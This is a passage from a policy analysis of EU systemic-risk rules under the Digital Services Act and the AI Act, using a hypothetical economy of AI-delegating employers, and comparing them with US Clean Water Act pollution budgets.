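Article 34 lists four groups of risk that every assessment must cover: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights, including media pluralism; "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", and on public security; and gender-based violence and harm to public health, children and people's physical or mental well-being. The list is open-ended, so a company may have to consider other risks. Because effects need only be foreseeable, a company can't wait for proof that harm has occurred.

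### Lawful content and ordinary design choices

Suppose a social network has 50 million users in the EU who each see 100 posts a day. Its engineers change the ranking formula to keep people reading longer, and the share of posts users see that are insulting but lawful rises from 4% to 6%. Each user sees two more insulting posts a day, which hardly anyone would notice, but that adds up to 100 million more views a day across the network. Nobody has posted anything illegal, and adjusting a ranking formula is routine work.

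The DSA covers this case because Article 34 applies to risks from a service's design and functioning as well as its use. Companies must consider how their ranking, moderation and advertising systems affect each risk, and under the law's preamble they should also consider lawful content that contributes to the risk. In February 2026, for example, the Commission issued a preliminary finding against TikTok over endless scrolling, automatic play and frequent notifications. The Commission was concerned that these features encourage compulsive use regardless of what the videos show.

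Martin Husovec, a legal scholar at the London School of Economics, argues in *The Digital Services Act's Red Line* (2024) that the Commission may not use Article 35 to make companies restrict particular kinds of lawful speech. In his view, only legislatures can decide what people may not say, and a general duty to reduce risks does not give the Commission that power. The Commission can still ask for measures that apply regardless of what a post says. If a false but lawful rumour about a vaccine were spreading, it could ask a platform to limit how many people a user can forward any message to, but not to delete the rumour.

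Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, notes that no European court has yet decided who is right. He also doubts that the distinction would fully protect speech. It is hard to design a measure against disinformation that treats all content alike, and large platforms already list restrictions on lawful content among their mitigation measures. Husovec's limit is persuasive as a rule about what officials may order. But a company that fears a fine can remove lawful posts without an order, and the users affected may never learn why.

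### Political judgements by private companies

Palumbo concludes that the DSA's duties and similar ones in the AI Act amount to a distinct form of regulation. Other EU laws also make companies assess risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but courts have spent decades working out what those rights mean. "Civic discourse" has no comparable legal definition, and people disagree politically about what healthy debate looks like. Each platform therefore has to decide for itself what it is protecting and how much risk is acceptable.

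To meet its systemic-risk duties, a platform company may have to decide whose freedom to limit. Palumbo calls this a "quasi-regulatory" power, because legislatures and governments normally make such choices. The European Commission supervises the companies and can influence their choices both beforehand and afterward, sometimes out of public view. It may then be hard to tell whether a restriction came from the company or the Commission.

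Palumbo thinks this may conflict with EU constitutional law. In *Meroni*, a 1950s case, the Court of Justice limited the powers that EU institutions can delegate to private bodies, to keep political choices with the institutions responsible for them. Palumbo claims only that nobody has yet properly examined whether the DSA breaks this rule. One reason to doubt that it does is that platforms were ranking and removing posts long before the DSA, so the EU did not give them that power. But the EU did make using that power a legal duty, and it requires platforms to explain publicly how they use it.

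He also points out that nobody has a general theory of how online services damage society as a system. Bank supervisors can trace debts between banks and estimate how losses would spread. Platforms have no comparable model for assessing whether their ranking formulas have damaged civic discourse, and the Commission has none for checking their assessments.

### What the Board has reported

Under Article 35(2), the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, must publish a yearly report with the Commission. The report must identify and assess the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks and set out best practices for reducing them. The Board published its first report on 18 November 2025. It drew largely on the platforms' own risk assessments and audits, along with contributions from researchers and civil society groups such as Eurochild, a children's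 rights network.

*Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks Under the Digital Services Act* (Scott, 2025) summarises the report's findings. Platforms reported child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and counterfeit goods. They also reported covert foreign interference, which increased around national elections. X reported that some users censor themselves after abuse and harassment. Companies and civil society groups worried that recommender systems, which choose what each user sees, promote harmful content because it attracts attention. The Board added that removing too much content can itself harm civic discourse. Scott also observes that regulators still depended on the companies to report problems.

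*Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026), a detailed critique published in April by the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, argues that the Board compiled what others had written instead of assessing it. The Board organised the risks under Article 34's headings without showing which were most common or how they differed between countries. It rarely linked a finding to a particular source. It listed the companies' countermeasures without judging whether they worked, and declined to call any of them best practice.

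Watolla's comparison of the companies' reports shows how hard that assessment would have been. Snapchat uses three levels of severity, Pinterest four and TikTok five, while Google uses no scale. Meta rated hate speech on Facebook at tier 4 before countermeasures and tier 2 after, but readers can't compare that drop with Pinterest's move from "medium" to "low". X attributed much of systemic risk to "bad actors" and offline events when it defined the term, which takes attention away from the company's own design choices.

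The Board wrote that its report "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised", meaning that the report describes risks but leaves out harm that has already happened. Watolla misreads this as saying that the Board ignored future threats. The omission leaves a different gap, because the report doesn't show how much harm these services have done.

In its second report, the European Board for Digital Services (2026) drew on a wider range of sources, including complaints bodies and data on moderation decisions. It covered some risks that companies had not identified, if several independent experts had confirmed them. It again declined to call any measure good practice, but said later editions would try to do so. It did not assess whether any company had complied with the law.

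The companies' assessments have covered civic discourse particularly thinly. Liberties and EPD, two European civil society organisations that work on rights and democracy, found that the first round dealt mainly with elections and overlooked issues such as polarisation and the wrongful removal of political posts. Their paper *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive change in the round published in November 2025. Elections are easier to assess than the quality of public debate over ten years, because an election has a date and candidates, and a company can count the fake accounts it removed beforehand.

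### Fines and commitments

By the end of August 2026 the Commission had imposed three fines under the DSA, totalling €870 million, and had closed cases by accepting binding commitments. The table lists the fines and three of the commitment cases, and shows whether each rests on the systemic-risk duties in Articles 34 and 35.

| Date | Company | Outcome | Main issue | Articles 34 and 35? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
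| August 2024 | TikTok | Commitment to withdraw a rewards scheme from the EU | Launch of the scheme without a prior risk assessment | Yes |
| June 2025 | AliExpress | Commitments | Illegal products, complaints, checks on sellers, transparency and data access | Partly |
| December 2025 | X | €120 million fine | Misleading verification badges, poor advertising archive, obstacles for researchers | No |
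| December 2025 | TikTok | Commitments | Advertising archive | No |
| May 2026 | Temu | €200 million fine | Assessment of risks from illegal products | Yes |
| July 2026 | AliExpress | €550 million fine | Assessment and reduction of risks from illegal products | Yes |

The AliExpress fine shows how the systemic-risk duties work. The Brussels Times' *EU fines AliExpress €550m as moderation failures leave users at risk* lists the Commission's objections. AliExpress had not properly assessed whether it had enough staff to review suspicious products, and it judged its moderation by a single figure that did not measure how well it kept illegal products off the site. It had also failed to examine how its recommendations and advertisements might spread illegal products. Sellers could avoid checks by listing goods in the wrong category.

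The Commission could therefore punish a careless assessment and weak precautions without showing that a particular toy had injured a particular child, which is a considerably looser requirement than usual. Jahangir (2026) reports in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* that AliExpress called the decision disproportionate and said it was considering its options.

Both fines so far for poor risk management, though, concern goods that other laws already forbid. Investigators can buy a toy, test it and count how many similar toys remain on sale. The best-known case about elections has moved more slowly. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after allegations of online manipulation. The Commission then opened proceedings against TikTok over its handling of risks to the election, including the manipulation of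 its recommender system, according to the digital rights group EFF. Neither that case nor any other about civic discourse had led to a fine by the end of August 2026.

### The first designated chatbot

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first time it had designated an AI chatbot. About 159.1 million people in the EU used ChatGPT's search function each month, more than three times the threshold for designation, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties.

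The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer from its own model or search the web. It is uncertain how far the duties extend beyond search. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) compare it with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its private messages. But they point out that Article 34 also covers a service's "related systems", which could include the rest of the chatbot. On that reading, OpenAI would have to assess how ChatGPT's ordinary answers affect public debate.

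Even under the narrower reading, OpenAI will have to consider how ChatGPT selects and cites sources, since this affects which news publishers people read. It must also give approved researchers access to data for studying systemic risks. AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation, is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites.

Chatbots can also come under the DSA as part of another service. In January 2026 the Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding functions from the chatbot Grok. The DSA probably doesn't cover an employer's use of a language model connected directly to its ordering system, however many decisions the model makes, because that use doesn't involve searching the web or publishing anything.

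### One assessment for each service

The DSA therefore does little about the 2,000 employers, but a legislature could apply the same structure to AI vendors. Suppose a law designated every AI vendor with more than 10% of the market and listed "loss of the ability to work without AI" as a risk. All three vendors would qualify. Each would have to study every year whether its customers' staff were losing essential skills, offer remedies such as a manual mode, and pay an auditor to check that it had done so properly. The regulator could fine a vendor for a careless study without proving that anybody had lost influence. Husovec's objection would hardly apply, because a duty to provide a manual mode does not restrict what anyone says.

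But each vendor would assess only its own service. After ten years in the example, AI makes about 65% of all decisions, and each vendor's systems account for just under 22 percentage points. Yet if the regulator asked how much difference each service had made, every vendor could again point to its two rivals. All three could report honestly, and the regulator still couldn't attribute any of the loss to anybody from their reports.

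It would be better to ask each vendor how many decisions its systems make and how many of those the customer's staff could still make themselves. A regulator could add up the answers if it made all three vendors use the same definitions. This has not happened under the DSA, where companies chose their own scales and the Board could not combine the results. The same gap already affects civic discourse. If someone uses six platforms and each makes their feed slightly angrier, each platform may fairly rate its own effect as minor.

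A threshold based on reach works best when a few companies dominate, because firms below it add to the total without having to assess anything. Twenty platforms with 40 million monthly users each would have 800 million in total, counting people once for every platform they use, and the Commission could designate none of them. If 20 vendors each had 5% of the market in the employers example, none would reach the 10% threshold, and the employers themselves would fall far below it, yet AI would still make 65% of the decisions.

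Competition also weakens the duty to reduce risk. A vendor whose software regularly made staff do a task by hand might lose customers to its two rivals, and the vendor could argue that the measure was disproportionate because it would not change the total risk. Common guidelines for all three vendors would weaken that argument. Article 35(3) lets the Commission issue non-binding guidelines on particular risks, as it did for elections in 2024.

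The DSA's data-access rules may be more useful for measuring a combined effect. Approved researchers can request data from several designated services, so they could study effects that no single company has reason to examine. In the employers example, they could ask all three vendors how often customers override the software and whether that rate is falling each year. They would still need the employers' help to find out whether staff could do the work without the software.

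## Systemic-risk duties for advanced AI models in the EU

The EU's AI Act already requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess systemic risks. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other firms can build products on it. Large language models are the main example. The duties resemble those the DSA places on large platforms, but they depend mainly on a model's capabilities rather than its number of users.

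### Four conditions in one definition

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk in a single long sentence, which sets four conditions:

- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It must have a significant impact on the Union market, the EU's single market.
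- That impact must come from the models' reach, or from harm that they do, or could foreseeably do, to people's health and safety, to public security, to fundamental rights or to "society as a whole".
- The risk must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the model's developer through software firms to the final users.

The definition doesn't require an incident, a victim or a breach of any rule. The words "society as a whole" also leave room for what Smuha calls societal harm, unlike the "single incident" laws in California, New York and Illinois.

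The market condition is harder to interpret. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, suggest that it reflects the Act's legal basis, the EU's power to harmonise rules for the single market. Read narrowly, the condition would cover only economic effects, so discrimination or damage to democracy would count only if it also affected trade. They prefer to treat the market as something that law creates and limits, so that a serious threat to fundamental rights affects the market too. They accept that the wording does not settle which reading is correct.

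The employers example could meet this condition even on the narrow reading. Costs, prices and jobs will change everywhere if AI takes over 65% of an economy's decisions. Read literally, the sentence doesn't require an impact that comes from the models' reach to be bad.

The example only partly meets the value-chain condition. A model's effects pass from a vendor to its customers, which Hacker and colleagues call vertical diffusion. But employers in the example delegate mainly because their competitors do, and the definition does not mention this horizontal pressure between employers.

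### Which models the duties cover

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

A common rule of thumb for estimating this number is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations if it is trained on 10 trillion tokens, which is below the threshold, and about 1.2 × 10²⁵ if it is trained on 20 trillion, which is above it. If a model crosses the threshold, its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic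 risk.

For smaller models, the Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data, types of input and output, test results and number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The invented economy has only 2,000 employers, so a vendor could supply all of them without reaching that number, although the Commission could still rely on other criteria.

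Legislators meant the compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations to cover only a handful of models. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update it or add tests based on capability.

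The rules can also miss a powerful model. ESM3, a model that designs proteins, took about 10²⁴ operations to train. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, argue that it could make several steps towards a biological weapon easier. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. Under its guidelines, the usual sign of such a model is the ability to generate language, which apparently means human language. Specialised software that orders stock or plans delivery routes could fall outside the rules for the same reason, however many decisions it makes.

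### Duties, fines and the first requests

Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that may come from its development, sale or use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and the equipment it runs on against theft and attack.

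These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The DSA's maximum is twice as high, at 6% of turnover.

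The Commission can also demand documents and test a model itself. If a test raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can request measures under Article 93 to reduce the risk, and fine a provider that does not comply. This power does not depend on an earlier breach, so it is broader than most of the tools a regulator could use against the 2,000 employers. The concern must still be about a particular model.

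The AI Office began enforcement in late August 2026 by sending providers two sets of formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety, security, independent testing and the monitoring of models already on the market. The Commission has not named the recipients, though they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Such requests come before any formal proceedings.

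In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). That month the AI Office also briefed its advisory forum on AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

The reported questions about risk have so far covered model security, how providers test and monitor their models, and what has gone wrong. This focus is understandable so soon after the break-in at Hugging Face. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) reports that experts saw two long-predicted risks in that attack, loss of control and the use of models for cyberattacks. An association of small technology companies complained that Europe had responded to the attack with silence. A slow transfer of decisions would not give the AI Office a similar reason to ask questions.

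### From five types of risk to four named risks

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns the Act's broad duties into detailed steps. Providers can show compliance by following the Code, and those that don't must do so by other means. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, that X has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and that Meta has not signed any of it.

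Appendix 1 to that chapter begins broadly. It lists five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include risks to "economic security" and democratic processes, and risks from "concentration of power". But it then names only four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
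- loss of control;
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

Hacker and colleagues call the result a compromise. Some participants in the drafting wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers, while others wanted to give fundamental rights equal attention. The broader approach would have made providers' duties less certain and their costs harder to predict. Hacker and colleagues object that large-scale discrimination and false information could threaten society as seriously as the four named risks.

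There is a practical case for the short list, though. A laboratory can test whether a model helps a novice plan a cyberattack, set a limit in advance and check the next model against that limit. No test on a model alone can show how much influence people will have over the economy in ten years. The Code reflects this difference by requiring providers to set measurable capability levels for the four named risks. For any other risk they identify, providers may use different criteria if such levels don't suit it.

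When enforcement began, the Commission listed threats to fundamental rights alongside the four risks named in the Code, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Code's list is therefore a minimum, and officials may expect more.

### Would a provider have to assess gradual disempowerment?

Of the four named risks, loss of control sounds closest to gradual disempowerment. The Code defines it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". In the employers example, every employer keeps that ability but loses the ability to manage without a model, which the definition does not cover. A haulage company can switch off its routing software, for example, but nobody on its staff can then plan the routes.

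The more promising route is Measure 2.1, which requires providers to look beyond the four named risks. A provider must list the risks that its model could pose, using the five broad types and the examples. It then considers the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic. Possible sources include the number of business users and the level of human oversight. Under the Code's recitals, signatories should also extrapolate current adoption rates when they identify risks. In the example, a vendor that did so in the first year would expect people's share of decisions to fall to about 35% within ten years.

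The Code also describes six features that make a risk more likely to count as systemic. The employers example has several of them:

| Feature | In the employers example |
|---|---|
| Grows with the model's capabilities | Probably, because better models can take over more kinds of decision |
| Grows with the model's reach | Yes |
| Can materialise quickly | No, it takes years |
| Can set off other systemic risks or chain reactions | Possibly, if lost influence in the economy weakens democratic control |
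| Is difficult or impossible to reverse | Yes, once staff have lost the necessary skills |
| A few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm | Only partly, because three vendors supply the AI but 2,000 employers choose to use it |

These features are optional, but three others, which repeat conditions from the Act, are compulsory: the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the market and be able to spread along the value chain. A careful provider would therefore probably have to consider gradual disempowerment, but could leave it out of the full assessment by concluding that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced models.

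The AI Office could make that harder without changing the law. Providers must consider relevant information from the Office and its scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. If the panel published evidence that customers were losing the ability to work without AI, each signatory would have to consider it when drawing up its list, but could still reach a different conclusion.

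### Three readings of "specific"

Much depends on what makes a risk "specific" to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues set out three possible readings:

- The *kind* of risk exists only with the most advanced models. Since older models can already help with cyberattacks and disinformation, this would exclude many of the risks that the Act's drafters had in mind.
- The *level* of risk, which combines probability and severity, is significantly higher with the most advanced models than with others.
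- The risk comes from abilities that the most advanced models *have*, even if older ones share them, such as writing text. This would include large-scale discrimination and hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact.

The authors would prefer a more open rule but conclude that the comparison of levels prevails. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and its recitals describe systemic risks as growing with capabilities. The Commission also assumes in its guidelines that high-impact capabilities are specific to the most advanced models.

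This reading can exclude a large risk and include a smaller one. Suppose an older model creates a 4% chance of €10 billion in damage and the newest model a 4.2% chance. The expected damage rises only from €400 million to €420 million, so the risk is probably not specific to the newest model. If the chance of a different kind of €10 billion loss rises from 0.1% to 1%, the expected damage rises tenfold, from €10 million to €100 million, so this smaller risk probably is specific to the newest model.

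Suppose the employers in the example had access only to older models and handed over 9% of their remaining decisions each year instead of 10%. After ten years, people would make 39% of decisions rather than 35%. A vendor could truthfully report that about 94% of the loss in human decisions would have happened with older models. The vendor would be applying the same but-for test, with older models in place of rival companies.

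The result would be different if older models could handle only routine work. Delegation might then stop while people still made most decisions, and only the newest models would push people's share below half. Hacker and colleagues make a related argument about discrimination. They note mixed evidence on whether larger models are more biased, but argue that the most advanced models do more harm because more people use and trust them. The same could be true of delegation. Settling the question would require measuring which decisions each generation of models can take over.

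Hallucinations seem harder to fit under the systemic-risk duties. One study found a rate of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4, both early models. If newer models make fewer errors, the risk looks less specific to them, unless people also believe the remaining errors more readily. Gradual disempowerment fits more easily, because employers have more reason to delegate as models become more reliable.

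Hacker and colleagues also describe a "moving target problem". When better models appear, an older one may no longer be among the most advanced, even though just as many people depend on it. This is a serious weakness for a loss that takes ten years, because employers may still be using models from several years before. The fixed compute threshold partly compensates, because a model above 10²⁵ operations stays above it however much compute its successors use. But the threshold will eventually include models that are no longer advanced. Because the definition compares models with one another and the presumption uses an absolute number, this mismatch will grow as developers use more compute.

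### Four levels of systemic risk

Hacker and colleagues propose a broader account of systemic risk, based on research into finance and complex systems. They look for damage on a large scale, collective harm beyond the sum of individual injuries, effects that may be irreversible, and connections that let a problem spread unpredictably. They then distinguish four levels at which such risks arise:

- *Single model*: many organisations rely on one model, so a bias in it affects hiring, lending and other fields at once.
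- *Several models*: different models fail together, perhaps because developers trained them on similar data.
- *Model and platform*: a platform spreads or amplifies what a model produces, as when the chatbot Grok generated sexual images of people on X without their consent.
- *Model and institution*: governments, courts, banks or police build AI into important decisions, and past bias or other weaknesses become part of how the institution works.

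The employers example meets their general criteria well. The loss affects the whole economy, is more than the sum of its parts and becomes hard to reverse, and competition spreads it from one employer to the next. The example fits the four levels less well, because most of their examples involve a model that malfunctions, discriminates or produces something harmful. The level of models within institutions comes closest, but the vendors' software works as intended. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, one of the three authors, has written about gradual loss in the scenario that Jedlička criticises, but this paper doesn't apply the framework to that kind of loss.

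The DSA arguably identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. Its duties apply whether or not a service is among the most advanced, and a company need not show an effect on the market before considering a risk. It also expressly covers discrimination, civic discourse and elections. As a result, a designated search engine that gives false answers about candidates clearly has to assess that risk, while the developer of the underlying model can dispute whether the risk is specific enough under the AI Act.

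They are persuasive about the wording, although the DSA's broader list does not help with software sold to employers, which is outside that law.

The AI Act and the DSA also overlap. When a model is built into a designated platform or search engine, a recital in the AI Act presumes that the DSA assessment satisfies the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. This could matter for ChatGPT, whose search function is now subject to the DSA. Hacker and colleagues warn that the presumption works only if companies assess the model and the platform together, because a platform can spread a model's errors to millions of people.

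The paper recommends removing both the link to the most advanced models and the market condition from the definition. Legislators could still limit the duties in Article 55 to large developers or powerful models, but openly as a practical choice, without implying that only such models can cause systemic risk. This would be clearer, and a vendor could no longer dismiss gradual disempowerment as not specific to the most advanced models. But providers' task would be less certain. The paper cites earlier work by Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario on a "convergence problem", in which engineers, lawyers and social scientists can reasonably model the same systemic risk in incompatible ways, and neither companies nor regulators have a principled way to choose between them.

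### Lawful effects that add up

Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, reached a similar diagnosis from a trade and consumer policy perspective in its April 2026 analysis of AI that influences what people see, believe and buy. It distinguishes between informational risks (such as the spread of misleading content), cognitive risks (such as the loss of shared standards for judging evidence) and behavioural risks (such as design that encourages dependence). Each product may be lawful and each effect small, but millions of repeated interactions can change a market or a public debate.

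According to Kommerskollegium, neither the DSA nor the AI Act deals well with the gradual erosion of people's thinking or of democracy when nothing illegal has occurred. The DSA recognises systemic risks but sets no enforceable threshold at which regulators must act on such erosion. The AI Act bans certain manipulative practices and regulates high-risk uses, but leaves the cumulative influence of lawful systems largely outside its scope. Market surveillance authorities oversee products and platform regulators oversee services, while societal risks have "no single regulatory owner".

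The evidence for such effects is uneven. Kommerskollegium cites large experiments in which changes to a social network affected voting and the emotions people expressed. It acknowledges that researchers still disagree about the size of effects such as filter bubbles, and that nobody has reliably measured the consequences for trade. This evidence is a stronger case for more monitoring than for strict limits.

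Kommerskollegium compares the present laws with early EU rules on chemicals, which dealt with one substance or hazard at a time. Those rules proved inadequate when people were exposed to many chemicals at once, and the EU later adopted a broader system called REACH. Kommerskollegium does not propose a new law for AI, but it wants the EU to recognise collective societal risks explicitly, treat recommendation systems and addictive design as central risks under the DSA, and apply the AI Act's ban on manipulation consistently. It also suggests that companies assess behavioural risks in advance and that regulators get better access to data. It says any new measure should follow a study of whether officials could monitor and verify its effects.

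Making better use of existing law is a sensible first step for the DSA, because its list of risks is open-ended. It is less convincing for the AI Act, because consistent enforcement can't address effects outside the law's scope. Some of the suggestions, such as a new risk category in legislation or compulsory assessments for more products, would probably require amending the law in any case.

These proposals would do little about the employers in the example. Kommerskollegium is concerned with systems that steer their users, but these managers understand what they are buying and choose it for good business reasons. Its observation about ownership does apply, because no authority is responsible for tracking how many decisions people still make. The AI Office supervises models, labour inspectors workplaces, and competition authorities markets.

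### Three covered vendors, 2,000 uncovered employers

If the three vendors train their own models with more than 10²⁵ operations, Article 55 will normally apply to all of them. If they build their software on another company's model, the duties fall mainly on that company. The 2,000 employers have no duties under Article 55 either way, because it applies only to providers of models.

Suppose one vendor does everything the Code could reasonably require. It decides that the loss of the ability to work without AI is a systemic risk from its model and estimates how likely and serious it is. It can gather information by surveying customers, forecasting adoption and analysing usage records without exposing confidential details, all methods the Code mentions. It can also offer a manual mode, since the Code's examples of safety measures include tools that help others reduce a risk.

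If the vendor still finds the risk unacceptable, the Code requires it to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model until the risk is acceptable. This requirement makes sense for a model that could help someone build a weapon and that no other model on the market can match. In the example, the vendor would lose its customers to its two rivals and hardly reduce the risk, so it has a strong incentive to find the risk acceptable or not specific to its model.

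The AI Office is better placed than any vendor to see the whole pattern. Each signatory must report to the Office how customers use its model and how it expects them to use it. From all three vendors' reports, the Office could estimate how quickly the economy was delegating decisions, if the vendors counted them the same way. But Article 55 sets no limit on total delegation, and the Office can order changes only to models. It could ask the vendors to provide a manual mode, but it could not require employers to keep staff who knew how to use it.

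## Rules that act on a total or a market without naming a wrongdoer

Unlike the EU's AI Act, American water law sets limits on totals, and British and German competition law lets officials change how a whole market works. In both cases, officials can act without showing that anyone broke a rule.

### A pollution budget for a river

The US Clean Water Act of 1972 treats pollution differently depending on how it reaches the water. A factory or sewage works that discharges through a pipe is a "point source" and needs a permit that limits what it may release. Most of the fertiliser, manure and soil that rain washes off the land is "nonpoint" pollution, which requires no federal permit.

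A river can stay dirty even if every permit holder complies. The Act therefore requires states to identify waters that remain impaired after the usual controls and to set a total maximum daily load for them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Water Act and Pollutant Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)* (2014) explains. This is a budget for one pollutant in one body of water. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the steps in GAO's *Clean Water Act* (2013). A state first decides what the water is for, such as swimming or trout, and what quality that use needs. It then estimates how much of the pollutant the water can take and still meet that standard, and divides the amount:

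permitted loads + diffuse loads + margin of safety = total maximum daily load

The margin covers what scientists don't know about the link between the pollution and the state of the water.

Suppose a river can take 100 kg of nitrogen a day. The state allows 40 kg for permit holders and 50 kg for farms and other diffuse sources, and keeps 10 kg as a margin. If eight factories each discharge 6 kg, the state can cut each permit to 5 kg to bring their total down from 48 kg to 40. It doesn't have to show that any one factory killed a fish or pushed the river over its limit, because under the Act it is enough that each factory adds to the total.

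But suppose the farms release 90 kg a day and nobody can order them to stop. The river then receives 130 kg a day, 30% more than it can take, even though every permit holder complies. If the state closed all eight factories, the farms would still use up all of the river's capacity except the margin.

Real budgets can be further out of balance than this. GAO describes a case in California where the regional water board allowed point sources 5.5 pounds of nitrogen a day and diffuse sources 8.5 pounds. The diffuse sources were releasing about 84 pounds, six times the two allowances combined, and would have had to cut their pollution by 90% to meet their allowance.

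### What the budgets achieved

By 2013 states had written about 50,000 of these budgets. GAO surveyed the state officials responsible for a random sample of 191 that were more than five years old. Where the officials knew the outcome, point sources had met their targets in 83% of cases and diffuse sources in 20%. The officials didn't know the outcome for 48% of the budgets covering diffuse pollution, so they could confirm success for only about one in ten of those budgets.

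The difference comes from the regulators' powers. States and EPA can write a factory's share into its permit, but they can usually only offer a farmer money to fence cattle out of a stream or plant grass along its banks. A few states go further, such as Washington, which requires dairies to have a plan for managing manure nutrients. Some budgets contain little detail about what farmers should do. The one for Mariposa Lake in Iowa set a single phosphorus limit for 580 acres of farmland without identifying which fields polluted most.

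Congress chose the voluntary approach in 1987, and some members said at the time that they would revisit it if it didn't work. In 2000 EPA tried to require each budget to include specific actions, a schedule and reasonable assurance that runoff would fall. Congress barred EPA from spending money on the rule, and EPA withdrew it in 2002. In a 2013 report, GAO advised Congress to reconsider the voluntary approach and asked EPA for stronger rules on what a budget must contain. GAO closed its advice to Congress in 2017 because Congress had not acted. As of December 2023, EPA still maintained that it had no authority to issue the stronger rules.

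Poor information added to the problem. Since 2008, a federal law has barred the Department of Agriculture from disclosing which farms take part in its conservation programs unless the farmers agree. The department's published figures covered areas averaging 10,000 square miles, but EPA needed to know what had happened beside particular streams. Some budgets also addressed the wrong problem. Experts who reviewed 25 budgets for GAO found that one, for an Alabama creek, aimed to correct low oxygen even though the samples showed no violation of the oxygen standard.

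Budgets for a total can work. In 1990 Congress capped power stations' emissions of sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain. Each large plant had to measure its emissions and hold an allowance for every ton, and by 2007 total emissions were below the limit set for 2010. That cap covered the sources it needed to control, whereas the water budgets assign a share to farms without giving anyone the power to enforce it.

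### The Chesapeake Bay

The largest of the water budgets covers the Chesapeake Bay, whose rivers drain parts of six states and the District of Columbia. EPA set it in 2010 after decades of weaker agreements. It expected the measures needed for 60% of the cuts to be in place by 2017, and the rest by 2025. Farm groups sued, arguing that a "total" load is a single number and that EPA had no power to divide it among sources or attach a deadline. A federal appeals court rejected their case in 2015.

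The results for 2025 appear in the Chesapeake Bay Program's *Chesapeake Bay watershed jurisdictions continue working toward nitrogen and phosphorus goals*. The amounts are in millions of pounds a year.

| Pollutant | 2009 | 2025 | Goal | Share of planned cut achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | 297.1 | 252.7 | 219.5 | 57% |
| Phosphorus | 16.8 | 13.2 | 12.8 | 90% |
| Sediment | 18,800 | 17,600 | 18,600 | 100% |

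Better sewage works account for 64% of the nitrogen cut since 2009, but between 2020 and 2025 the largest reductions came from diffuse sources such as farms and stormwater. Public money probably helped, since states pay farmers much of the cost of measures to reduce pollution, and Virginia has just committed a record $304 million to its scheme. So voluntary measures can work, but slowly and at public expense. Chesapeake Bay Magazine's *2025 pollution deadline* reports that officials had accepted by autumn 2022 that they would miss the 2025 deadline. The states will now pursue the same targets until 2030, revise them, and plan to meet the new ones by 2040.

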